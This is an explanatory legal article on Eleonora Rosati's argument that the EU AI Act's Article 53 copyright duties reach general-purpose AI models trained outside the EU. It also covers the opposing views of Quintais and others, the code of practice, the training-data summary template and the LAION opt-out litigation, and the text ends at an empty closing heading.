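# Eleonora Rosati on the EU AI Act's copyright obligations for general-purpose AI models

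## How copyright duties entered the AI Act, 2019 to 2024

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Article 53, in that chapter, imposes two copyright duties on a model's provider, which is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Many of the largest models come from American and Chinese companies, which may do all their copying outside the EU, and lawyers disagree about how far the duties apply to that copying. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar, argues that they cover any model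 offered in the EU, wherever its provider trained it.

Rosati is Professor of Intellectual Property Law at Stockholm University. According to her official university profile, *Eleonora Rosati*, she has also been Of Counsel (an affiliated lawyer, usually not a partner) at the law firm Bird & Bird since 2019. Bird & Bird's *Eleonora Rosati* confirms the role. She has been a permanent member of The IPKat, a specialist blog on intellectual property, since 2012 and has written over 1,000 posts for it. Her work on Article 53 is of particular interest to EU copyright lawyers because the article relies on a 2019 copyright directive, and she has written an article-by-article commentary on that directive as well as a monograph on the copyright case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The Stockholm profile discloses research grants from organisations with opposed interests in copyright, including the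 record industry's international federation, Facebook and Wikimedia. Kevin Bercimuelle-Chamot, not Rosati, wrote the IPKat post on the AI Act's publication in July 2024.

### Why training needs a copyright exception

EU law gives authors a broad exclusive right over copying. Article 2 of Directive 2001/29 covers reproduction that is direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, whole or partial. To train a language model, a developer crawls websites or downloads ready-made datasets and stores the files. The developer then cleans the files and removes duplicates, which usually means writing new versions. Next, the developer cuts the text into short fragments and runs these through the model repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished weights contain any copies. The earlier steps are much less open to argument, because storing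 a novel on a server reproduces it, and the right applies even if no human ever reads the stored file. The developer therefore needs either the rightholder's permission or an exception.

The 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market (*Directive (EU) 2019/790*, the DSM Directive) contains two exceptions that might apply. Both concern text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

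Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and national libraries, mine text and data for scientific research. They must have lawful access to the material, for example through a subscription, but rightholders cannot then opt out. Member states need not provide for any payment to rightholders for this use, according to *The New Copyright Directive*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the two articles.

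Commercial developers have to rely on Article 4, headed *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, which entered the directive late in the negotiations after a Dutch proposal. Anyone may use it for any purpose, including a commercial one, and unlike Article 3 it covers computer programs. But its conditions are tighter. The works must be "lawfully accessible", which, read literally, excludes a text that the miner could reach only by bypassing a paywall. The miner may keep its copies only for as long as mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only where rightholders have not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by "machine-readable means" for content publicly available online.

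A newspaper that opts out by putting a machine-readable reservation on its website takes its articles out of the exception. Anyone who wants to copy them must then ask permission, as copyright ordinarily requires, but the newspaper gains no new right against AI companies. Without a reservation, the articles remain open to mining free of charge. Article 4 does not prescribe a file format for the reservation. The exception permits only "reproductions and extractions", so a provider whose model later shows a user a long passage from one of the articles needs some other justification for doing so.

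### From the 2021 proposal to Article 53

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no copyright duties for model providers. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year later, about a week before the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. By the time the European Parliament endorsed its own position on 14 June 2023, generative AI had become a political subject. Parliament's text would have required developers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyright-protected training data. Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023. As European Sources Online records, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

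The final version is broader than Parliament's proposal. The summary now covers training content generally, whether or not copyright protects it, and there is a separate duty to have a copyright policy. The law firm Freshfields describes the copyright additions as "apparently aimed at preventing a 'race to the bottom'" in AI training.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the copyright duties. Point (c) of the first paragraph requires every provider to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright" and on related rights, such as those of performers and record producers. Among other things, the policy must serve to "identify and comply with" reservations made under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed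 summary about the content used for training", using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, are generally exempt from the documentation duties in points (a) and (b), but not from (c) and (d).

Article 53 also lets providers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code and the template, both from 2025, supply much of the detail. The Act explains the two duties only in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble.

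Recital 105 connects training with the 2019 directive's exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). That connection had been in some doubt because the directive predates the boom in generative AI. According to the recital, developers may use TDM techniques "extensively" to retrieve and analyse the content that large models need. Where a rightholder has validly opted out, a provider must obtain authorisation to mine the work. The recital treats TDM as something developers may use during training, without equating the two, so a lawyer can still argue that some later step falls outside the exception.

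Rosati and her critics disagree over the passage in Recital 106 under which any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts underpinning the training" take place. The stated reason is to ensure "a level playing field". Suppose two companies sell competing models in Germany. One trains in Munich, skips every work whose owner has opted out, and pays for the licences it wants. The other trains in a country where the law allows the same copying without any opt-out, so it uses everything and sells to the same customers with a richer dataset and lower costs. The recital is meant to remove the second company's advantage, which would otherwise also give the first a good reason to move its training abroad.

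Barry Scannell notes in *All AIs on the EU* (2025) that recitals, such as recital 106, help to interpret the articles but lack their legal force, and that Article 53 itself contains nothing about extraterritorial reach. This point is fair but easy to overstate, because Article 2, which is binding, applies the rules to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A company in California that does this therefore owes the Article 53 duties regardless of the recital. Only the further claim that its copyright policy must govern copying done in California depends on recital 106.

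The recital is also narrower than some summaries suggest. João Pedro Quintais observes in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) that its extraterritorial wording refers explicitly only to the policy duty, with its emphasis on the opt-out. *Recital 107*, on the training-data summary, has no such wording. This probably matters little in practice, since a duty to describe a dataset does not depend on where the dataset was assembled. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with regard for trade secrets. A provider might, for example, list the main data collections used to train the model. The stated purpose is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights.

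### A regulator's duty and a rightholder's claim

That purpose presupposes that copyright is enforced outside the AI Act, as *Recital 108* makes explicit. The AI Office is to monitor whether providers have fulfilled the two duties "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data". The Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules under EU law.

A novelist in Lyon might reserve her rights in machine-readable form, and a provider might then copy her novel onto servers in Virginia, train a model there, and offer the model in France. This would raise two separate legal questions.

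One dispute is between the provider and the AI Office, over whether the provider has a policy that identifies and respects reservations like the novelist's. If recital 106 is a sound guide to Article 53, the provider cannot defend itself by saying that its servers were in Virginia. Under Article 101 of the Act, a provider in breach risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The novelist is not a party to this dispute, and Article 53 awards her no damages. Given recital 108, her single book would hardly matter to the assessment.

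Whether the provider infringed her copyright is a separate question, which she must take to court. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs only acts done on its territory. Courts in the EU judge infringement by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. If she claims under French law, she needs an infringing act in France, but the copying happened in Virginia. She could point to a different act, perhaps the model reproducing her prose for French users, or argue that French law covers copying abroad for a model destined for France. She could also sue in the United States under American law, where EU opt-outs have no force of their own. A finding by the AI Office that the provider's policy was inadequate would not establish an infringing act in France.

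Conversely, a provider with an excellent copyright policy may overlook one author's reservation of rights because of a software fault. The AI Office might not object, but the author could well win an infringement claim if the copying took place in Paris.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence* (2024) contrasts the property logic of copyright, which lets an owner exclude others, with the AI Act's regulation in the public interest. Like the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), the AI Act sets "preventive, general and abstract obligations" that codes of conduct and individual companies then make concrete.

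On that account, recital 106 looks fairly ordinary. The EU often sets conditions for products made elsewhere, and a condition of sale does not declare anything that happened in Virginia unlawful. The phrase "comply with Union law on copyright" is harder to interpret. Because EU copyright law has territorial limits, a provider might argue that it complies even if it ignores opt-outs in places where that law does not apply. This reading is hard to square with recital 106, because it restores the competitive advantage that the recital is meant to remove. On the wider reading, the policy must treat copying in Virginia as though EU law governed it, and the EU then obtains through market access much of what its copyright law cannot reach directly. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post calls it "doubtful" whether the Act can overcome the territorial limits of intellectual property law in this way. Rosati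 accepts the wider reading, along with its tension with territoriality.

### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its copyright duties arrived in stages.

| Date | What applies | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53 duties, for models placed on the market from this date | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to investigate and to fine | Article 113, general date |
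| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |

Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models starts on 2 August 2026, a year after Article 53 begins to apply. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended *Article 113* sets that day as the general date and lists the parts of the Act that apply sooner. Chapter V, which contains Article 53, is listed for August 2025. So is the chapter containing Article 101, on fines for these providers, but Article 101 itself is expressly excluded. The investigative powers are in a section of Chapter IX that is not listed, so the general date applies to them too. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* drew attention to this because many reports had given August 2025 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives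 the 2026 date.

For a year, the Commission could not punish providers of new models for neglecting their duties. It has had that power since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and those models include many whose training first set off the dispute with authors and publishers.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the copyright dates unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out 43 numbered amendments, none of which alters the Article 53 duties, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or the three dates in the table. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late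 technical standards for high-risk systems and slow preparation by national authorities, which had little to do with general-purpose models. The amendment closest to the copyright duties is a new Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the Article 53 duties and publish the result, but the new wording drops its power to give a code general validity across the EU.

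## Rosati's 2024 argument on models trained outside the EU

Rosati's case for the wider reading takes up about three pages of *Infringing AI* (2024), an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Most of the article is about who is liable when a model's output reproduces a protected song or film character. Rosati introduced it in a post on the IPKat blog on 1 November 2024. According to the article's disclosure, Rosati prepared it at the request of the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' trade body, and the views are the author's alone. Record companies stand to gain from a broad reading of Article 53, but the argument rests on public statutes and judgments that readers can check.

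### From the sale back to the training

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to development work on a model before the provider places it on the market. A company that trains a model lawfully abroad therefore has no obligations under Article 53 while it keeps the model out of the EU. Rosati argues that once the company offers the model there, all the copyright-relevant steps that led to it must comply with EU law, regardless of where the company copied the works or whether the copying was lawful in that country.

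Rosati goes a little beyond the wording of Article 53(1)(c) by writing as though the duty were to comply, not only to have a policy for complying.

Complying with EU law may also take more than respecting opt-outs. In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for "Research" and "Learning"*, Rosati (2025) concludes that no exception fully covers unlicensed AI training, because text and data mining is only one part of that training. If that is right, and if every step abroad must meet EU standards, a foreign provider might need licences even from rightholders who never opted out. Neither article states this explicitly, but it follows from reading them together. It would make applying EU standards abroad considerably more expensive for providers.

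Rosati concedes that the approach raises concerns about sovereignty, comity (the restraint that states show towards one another's laws) and potentially the territoriality of copyright. In 2024 she made the modest reply that the approach is "not unprecedented". Her later wording is firmer. A footnote in the 2025 article on research exceptions cites the same pages for the view that this is not an extraterritorial application of EU law, and *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI* (2025), written at the request of the 4iP Council, calls the extraterritorial label erroneous. She sounded more tentative when giving evidence to a House of Lords committee in November 2025, speaking of an "alleged extraterritorial effect" that might, depending on the interpretation, turn Article 4 of the DSM Directive into a global standard (*AI and copyright*, 2025). She added that Article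 53 had not yet been applied.

Whether the label fits depends on how broad the claim is. If the claim is only that nobody may sell a model in the EU without a suitable copyright policy, then the EU is regulating its own market and the label is misleading. But in the 2024 passage, Rosati concludes that applying EU law "also to those acts" is justified, meaning the extraction and copying done for training, wherever they took place. This much broader claim is the one that needs the precedents.

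### What the precedents support

The 1971 Phonograms Convention, a treaty against record piracy, obliges member countries under Article 2 to let record producers stop the import of copies made without their consent. Rosati points out that this applies even if the exporting country did not require consent. A factory might therefore press records legally at home but be unable to ship them to France.

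The convention therefore supports one important premise, that lawful production abroad does not guarantee lawful entry. But the record that customs officers stop is a copy, whereas a language model arrives as a file of numerical weights. The comparison is close if a work can be recovered from those weights. Otherwise, the copies remain on a foreign server, and only something made with their help has crossed the border.

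Under the law of the place of protection, French law would govern the Lyon novelist's French claim. In the EU, this rule comes from Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation. Lawyers commonly find it in Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention too, although Rosati notes that some critics dispute this reading. The rule alone does not help either side much, because it requires a court to apply German law to a claim for protection in Germany but does not determine when copying on a foreign server counts as an act in Germany.

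Courts have developed two tests for online acts. Accessibility requires only that people in the country can reach the content, while targeting requires that the defendant aimed the act at the public there. Rosati observes that targeting is increasingly used in the UK and the EU. In *TuneIn* (2021), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales upheld a ruling that an online platform infringed UK copyright by giving UK customers access to radio stations that had no licence for the UK. The UK Supreme Court confirmed the general approach in *Lifestyle Equities* (2024), a trade mark dispute about goods that Amazon's American website offered to British shoppers. The EU's Court of Justice has used targeting for the right to distribute copies and for the EU's special right in databases.

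These cases establish that somebody who serves a local public cannot escape local law by using a foreign server. In each case, however, a radio stream, an offer of goods or a delivered copy reached that public. A court can sensibly ask which audience a defendant meant to reach by streaming or selling, but copying a novel onto a training server involves no audience. Evidence of targeting can show that a provider offers its model to Germans, but it is much harder to see how it could show that the provider made its training copies in Germany.

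*Mircom* (2021) matters most to Rosati because it seems to offer a way around this difficulty. The case was about peer-to-peer file sharing, in which each user's computer downloads small pieces of a file and automatically uploads them to others. On Rosati's account, although a single piece is useless by itself, the Court of Justice judged the process as a whole by its intended result, which was that other users obtained the complete file. A user who had agreed to the automatic uploading, after receiving information about how the software worked, was therefore making the work available to the public.

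Rosati draws a functional approach from this and similar judgments, under which a court characterises an act by its ultimate objective. Mining is done to train a model, and the model is trained so that it can be offered in the EU. The copying is therefore part of a broader process that ends in the EU, and EU law may govern the whole process.

*Mircom* does not fully support this inference. The pieces in that case combined into the film or song that the claimant owned, whereas training copies do not normally recombine into the newspaper or novel they came from. The dispute also concerned customers of a Belgian internet provider, so the court was deciding what kind of act they had performed and did not need to treat an act abroad as occurring in the EU. The question about training copies is where they were made.

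The functional approach also needs a limit. Suppose a chemist in Boston photocopies journal articles, as American law allows, and uses them to design a drug that her employer sells in France. The photocopies were functional to a product on the EU market, but it would be surprising if French copyright law governed them. Rosati could reply that the EU legislature has singled out AI models in recital 106 and has said nothing similar about drugs. This seems a good reply, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the recital. The precedents show that the law takes a similar approach elsewhere, but they probably do not show that EU copyright law would apply to the foreign copies without the recital.

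### Models already on the market

The German copyright scholar Alexander Peukert had argued that Article 53 cannot apply to models that providers trained outside the EU and offered in it before the Act entered into force, because EU law generally forbids retroactive rules. Rosati thinks this needs qualifying because, according to a 2022 Grand Chamber judgment, a new rule does not apply to situations that became final under the old law but does apply to their future effects. If a provider launched a model in 2023 and upgrades it once the Act applies, the upgrade's effects are not yet final, so the Act can govern them without being retroactive.

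The article's transition dates do not match the Act. According to the body of the article, the duty to publish a training-data summary applies from August 2027 to models placed on the market before 2 August 2024. Under Article 111(3), the cut-off is 2 August 2025, and the provision covers the copyright policy as well as the summary. In the article's executive summary, the cut-off is "twelve months before the entry into force" of the Act, which would mean August 2023. The true cut-off is twelve months after entry into force, so this may be a slip. The difference affects models such as one first placed on the EU market in January 2025. Its provider has until August 2027 to comply, but either of the article's dates would exclude the model from the transitional group.

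The mistake does not undermine the reasoning about upgrades, but Article 111(3) makes that reasoning less necessary because the Act itself brings older models under its rules by 2027. It is harder to say what a provider should do about copying it finished years ago. The provider still sells the old model, but the copying behind it looks very much like a situation that became final under the old law. Rosati's example of an upgrade does not settle this unless the provider also copied new material for the upgrade.

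### Quintais's objection

João Pedro Quintais of the University of Amsterdam answers Rosati by name in his 2024 post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. He made the same case in a June 2025 policy brief of the same title for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The brief discloses that the Lisbon Council's research project had support from Meta and Google, which both develop models that Article 53 could affect. It also states that Quintais worked with academic independence, and his central objection had already appeared in the 2024 post.

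Recitals are not binding, which was already clear before Quintais wrote. He objects that recital 106 goes beyond explaining Article 53(1)(c). He reads the article as leaving the ordinary rules on applicable law in place, so a provider that does all its mining in Virginia breaks no EU rule by doing so. Recital 106 would extend the copyright policy required by the article to that mining. In his view, this adds a new rule about territorial reach, which the Court of Justice does not allow a recital to do.

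Quintais thinks the functional argument does not help because it merges activities that copyright law treats separately. Mining involves the rights of reproduction and extraction, while different rules govern offering a trained model. The AI Act also distinguishes between training a model, placing it on the market and building it into a larger system.

This is convincing as an account of copyright infringement. None of the cases Rosati cites clearly treats a training copy made in Virginia as if it were made in Germany, and the EU is unlikely to have changed the territorial limits of copyright through a recital in a law about AI.

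The objection is weaker against the AI Act duty. Article 53(1)(c) does not specify which copying the policy must cover, and recitals are partly meant to clarify such ambiguities. Quintais finds it odd to penalise a provider that has respected all the copyright rules that applied to it. That would be odd if the fine punished infringement, but the fine would enforce a condition for selling in the EU, much like the EU's restrictions on seal products.

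Several scholars defend the duty on this regulatory basis. Quintais reports that Giuseppe Abbamonte treats it as a "market entry requirement" that follows from Article 2(1)(a), the Act's binding rule on its scope. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga argue from the same provision that the EU's copyright directives acquire direct effect against private companies outside the EU. Quintais resists that conclusion. But in a passage quoted in the Lisbon Council brief, Stieper and Denga also deny that selling a model in a member state sufficiently connects the earlier copying abroad to that state. On their view, a provider can owe the duty without having infringed anyone's copyright. This achieves most of the practical result of Rosati's argument without relying on *Mircom*.

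Rosati lists Katharina de la Durantaye among those who do not accept even this much, for arguing that Article 53(1)(c) does not achieve the aim set out in recital 106.

### A model from Japan

Peukert illustrates the problem with a model trained in Japan, and Quintais takes up the example. In a slightly fuller version, a Tokyo company trains a model on the archive of a German newspaper that has opted out in machine-readable form. Japanese law has a broad exception for such uses, and the example assumes that it permits the copying. The company took the archive from a dataset on a Japanese server, so no computer in the EU was involved. It then sells the model in Germany.

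On Rosati's reading, EU law does not affect the company until it sells the model in the EU. From then on, its copyright policy must treat the copying in Tokyo as though it had to meet EU standards. Because the newspaper's opt-out took the archive out of the Article 4 exception, the company needed a licence, even if it complied with Japanese law. It can obtain a licence, retrain without the archive or stay out of the EU. Rosati made much the same point to the Lords committee, saying that models trained in other countries "might be unusable" in the EU.

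The newspaper's own position is less clear. If the functional argument extends to copyright law itself, the publisher could sue in Germany over copies that exist only in Tokyo. Rosati does not address such a claim in her three pages.

On Quintais's reading, the publisher would probably lose. A German court might not have jurisdiction, because the copying took place outside the EU. If the court did hear the case, it would apply Japanese law to the training and find no infringement. Article 4 of the DSM Directive would not apply when the company puts the finished model on sale, because no mining takes place at that point. The company could tell the AI Office that it had complied with EU copyright law because it had not broken any part that applied. Quintais accepts that if recital 106 were binding, the company would be in breach of the AI Act, though still not of copyright.

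Under the purely regulatory reading, the publisher loses its infringement claim over the training copies, but the AI Office may still find the company's copyright policy inadequate.

The outcome may change if the company's own crawler collected the articles from the newspaper's server in Frankfurt. Quintais accepts that scraping can have a clear connection to the EU, in which case the company must respect the opt-out even on the narrow reading. Peukert has proposed a general test under which the copyright-policy duty would depend on whether the provider scraped websites on EU servers. In 2024 Quintais thought that ordinary territorial rules already produced this result.

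By 2025 Quintais was more doubtful that the test would work in practice. Large websites often keep copies on servers around the world to shorten loading times, so a crawler in Tokyo may receive a Frankfurt newspaper's pages from a server in Osaka. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a case about jurisdiction, the Court of Justice held that a server whose location is uncertain cannot be treated as the place where the harm originated. Because of this uncertainty, Quintais advises providers to be cautious, since a company may struggle to prove that none of its mining took place in the EU.

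The test would also leave a gap for companies that do not crawl the web themselves. Organisations that assemble public datasets, such as Common Crawl and LAION, are not providers of general-purpose models in that role, so they have no duties under Article 53. Quintais finds it hard to see how a model provider could make an opt-out effective for material that someone else had lawfully collected. This is also a problem for Rosati's reading, and arguably a bigger one, because she would hold the provider responsible for the copying done to build the dataset, wherever it occurred.

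If the finished model shows one of the newspaper's articles to a reader in Munich, that output raises a separate question. Rosati and Quintais agree that the mining exceptions do not cover making protected content public, so the publisher could base its claim over the output on an act in Germany, without relying on the copies made in Tokyo.

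## The code of practice and the training-data template, 2025 to 2026

The code's copyright chapter and the AI Office's template for the training-data summary appeared in July 2025. Rosati discussed the code in two articles that year. She objects to the code's treatment of lawful access and thinks the proper way to opt out is still unsettled. Her comment on the summary dates from 2024, before the template existed, so it can be checked against the published version.

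### What signatories promise

Independent experts drafted the code, and providers may choose whether to sign it. Alexander Peukert, whose view of older models Rosati had disputed a year earlier, co-chaired the copyright group. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out five measures.

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory puts its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date, and applies it to every general-purpose model it places on the EU market. The code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy, so rightholders may never see the details.

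Measure 1.2 concerns lawful access, a condition of the TDM exceptions. Signatories that crawl the web promise not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and to avoid websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

Rosati objects that access can be unlawful in many other situations. On her reading of the Court of Justice's case law, access is lawful only if the rightholder or the law has authorised it. Access to a pirated novel on an obscure website would therefore be unlawful even if no court had ruled against the site. She also notes that rightholders can restrict access by contract, whereas the code mentions only technical barriers. Some scholars take a looser view of lawful access. The criticism is also slightly unfair, because the promises are meant to "help ensure" lawful access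 and the code does not define the term. But she is right that a signatory could keep both promises and still copy from an unlawful source.

Measure 1.3 deals with opt-outs. Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Robots.txt does little for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's websites. Crawlers must also obey other machine-readable signals, such as metadata attached to an image, if a standards body has adopted them, or if rightholders use them widely and talks at EU level have produced general agreement on them. A newspaper might fear that blocking an AI crawler will hurt its place in search results, so the code encourages signatories with search engines to prevent this.

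These promises cover crawling that signatories do themselves or commission. For content that third parties have already scraped, the code only notes that copyright law still applies, so the gap Quintais identified for ready-made datasets remains.

Under Measure 1.4, which covers outputs, signatories promise proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against such uses in the documentation. Under Measure 1.5, they name a contact for rightholders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the code. They must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

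The code does not limit the crawling measures to servers in the EU, so a signatory that crawls from Virginia for a model it will sell in France must still obey robots.txt. But the code's warning about liability under national copyright law refers to acts "in the territory of the relevant Member State". This combination seems closest to the purely regulatory reading of Article 53, which separates the duty to have a copyright policy from infringement. It gives Rosati much of the practical result she wants, but no support for applying EU copyright law itself to copies made abroad.

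### What a signature proves

According to the code, adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act and does not constitute compliance with copyright law. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that they get no presumption of conformity.

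Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so neither made the copyright commitments. Both must still comply with Article 53 and show that they do in some other way.

Rosati argues that the TDM exceptions cover only part of AI development, a position she restated in The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025). The code's crawling measures are designed to keep providers within those exceptions. It therefore seems that a signatory could comply fully with the code and still need licences, although this is an inference from her general position.

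### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form in three parts. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the size of the training data in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). The provider lists the sources of the data in the second part. In the third, it describes how it handled opt-outs and illegal content and states whether it has signed the code.

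The amount of detail depends on the source.

| Source of training data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether such licences exist, and the type of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
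| Websites crawled by or for the provider | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the most-scraped domains |
| User data | The services that supplied it, in general terms |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name each dataset of more than 300 billion tokens.

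For crawled websites, the provider ranks the domain names by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. A large company that collected training data from 2 million domains must therefore list 200,000 of them. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would list 1,000 if it had crawled 2 million domains and 500 if it had crawled 10,000.

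Web content is very unevenly distributed across domains, so the top tenth of domains probably accounts for much more than a tenth of the data. But the domain list omits websites whose content the provider obtained through a public dataset such as Common Crawl. The provider names the dataset instead, if it is large enough.

The Commission gives two main reasons for not requiring a list of works. Article 53 requires only a "summary", and providers have trade secrets to protect, including the exact mix of their data. The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rightholders concerned are already parties to the agreements. When it consulted on these issues, it received more than 430 responses in 2024 and later comments from 111 stakeholders.

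### Can an author find one book?

Rosati wrote in 2024 that the summary was intended to make it easier to prove that a provider had access to a work or derived something from it. Copyright does not protect against independent creation, so a claimant must show that an output derives from her work, but she usually cannot see the training data.

The summary would be of limited help to the novelist in Lyon. If her novel appeared only on her own small website, the large company in the example could almost certainly leave the site off its list. If the novel was in a big online library, the list might include the library's domain, but she still would not know whether the crawler had taken her book. The AI Office will not check for her. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain, but this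 is voluntary, and an answer about a domain may not settle whether the provider used her book.

The novelist would learn more if the provider had named a public dataset, because she could download it and search for her novel. Even then, the provider might have used only part of the dataset, and it only has to describe its general approach to choosing that part.

A newspaper is in a stronger position because it usually owns most of the content on its domain. If the domain is on the list, that is good evidence that the provider used something of value to the newspaper. The newspaper could use that evidence to seek a licence, or to support a request for information under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights.

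Rosati's point applies more to large publishers than to individual authors. The summary can help establish access, but it cannot show that a particular output came from a particular work.

Evidence of training has already become an issue before the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2026, an Advocate General, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they rule, examined a Hungarian publisher's dispute with Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but thought the Gemini chatbot had presumably used them to answer users' questions. The template does not require providers to disclose material that a model retrieves this way unless the model also learns from it. The dispute also predates August 2025, so Google has until August 2027 to publish summaries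 for the models involved.

Two weeks before the template appeared, IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quoted a statement from rightholders calling it "essential" that the template allow effective enforcement of copyright. Open Future, which favours open access to knowledge, also wants more disclosure. Its *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) names fair remuneration and meaningful transparency as the main things missing from the present framework.

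Another approach would be to presume that a provider had used protected content unless it proved otherwise. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, treats such a presumption as a major barrier to data access. The presumption would help the novelist more than a longer list of domains, but it would require providers to prove that their huge datasets did not contain the protected content.

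### When is an opt-out machine-readable?

The DSM Directive does not define "machine-readable means". In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, Rosati (2025) found that the term's meaning remained open after the code's release. In 2024, courts in Amsterdam and Hungary had pointed to robots.txt as an appropriate method. The Hamburg Regional Court thought that ordinary language should also be enough, because crawlers could understand it.

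The Hamburg case concerned a 2021 download by LAION, a non-profit organisation that built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. As Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains, LAION had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, which prohibited automated downloading.

On 10 December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, the court held that a reservation is machine-readable if a machine can perceive and interpret it, whatever the technology. Kneschke had not shown that machines could do this with plain-language reservations in 2021, so the Article 4 exception covered LAION's copying.

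Rosati had argued a few months earlier that the burden of proof should instead fall on the defendant. The absence of a valid opt-out is a condition of the exception, and defendants normally have to prove that an exception applies. On that approach, LAION would have had to show that machines could not interpret the agency's terms in 2021, which might have changed the result under Article 4.

Kneschke would still have lost, because the court also accepted that LAION could rely on Article 3, the research exception, which has no opt-out. Rosati had criticised the lower court for reaching the same conclusion. She doubted that LAION qualified as a research organisation, because it had no formal recognition from a public authority and employees of a commercial partner held key positions in it. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

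Even if the ruling on opt-outs survives, it may soon be outdated. Open Future, writing on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, doubted that a court would reach the same conclusion about a download made in 2025. Current language models can easily interpret a sentence that prohibits scraping, so plain-language opt-outs may now meet the court's test. A provider that follows only robots.txt and the agreed protocols could then meet its commitments under the code while ignoring a valid reservation. The code allows for this by preserving rightholders' freedom to opt out in any appropriate manner.

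A common list of protocols would reduce the uncertainty, and Knowledgespeak's *European Commission launches consultation on text and data mining opt-out protocols* reports that the Commission has begun consulting on them. Biga supports standardised, machine-readable reservations. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), written for a technology industry association's project, favours international standards and warns that the Commission could raise costs by mandating ineffective mechanisms. Open Future warns in its second Wolters Kluwer post that without shared, openly governed standards, private intermediaries could make paying for each crawl a normal condition of access to the open web.

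### Enforcement and reform in 2026

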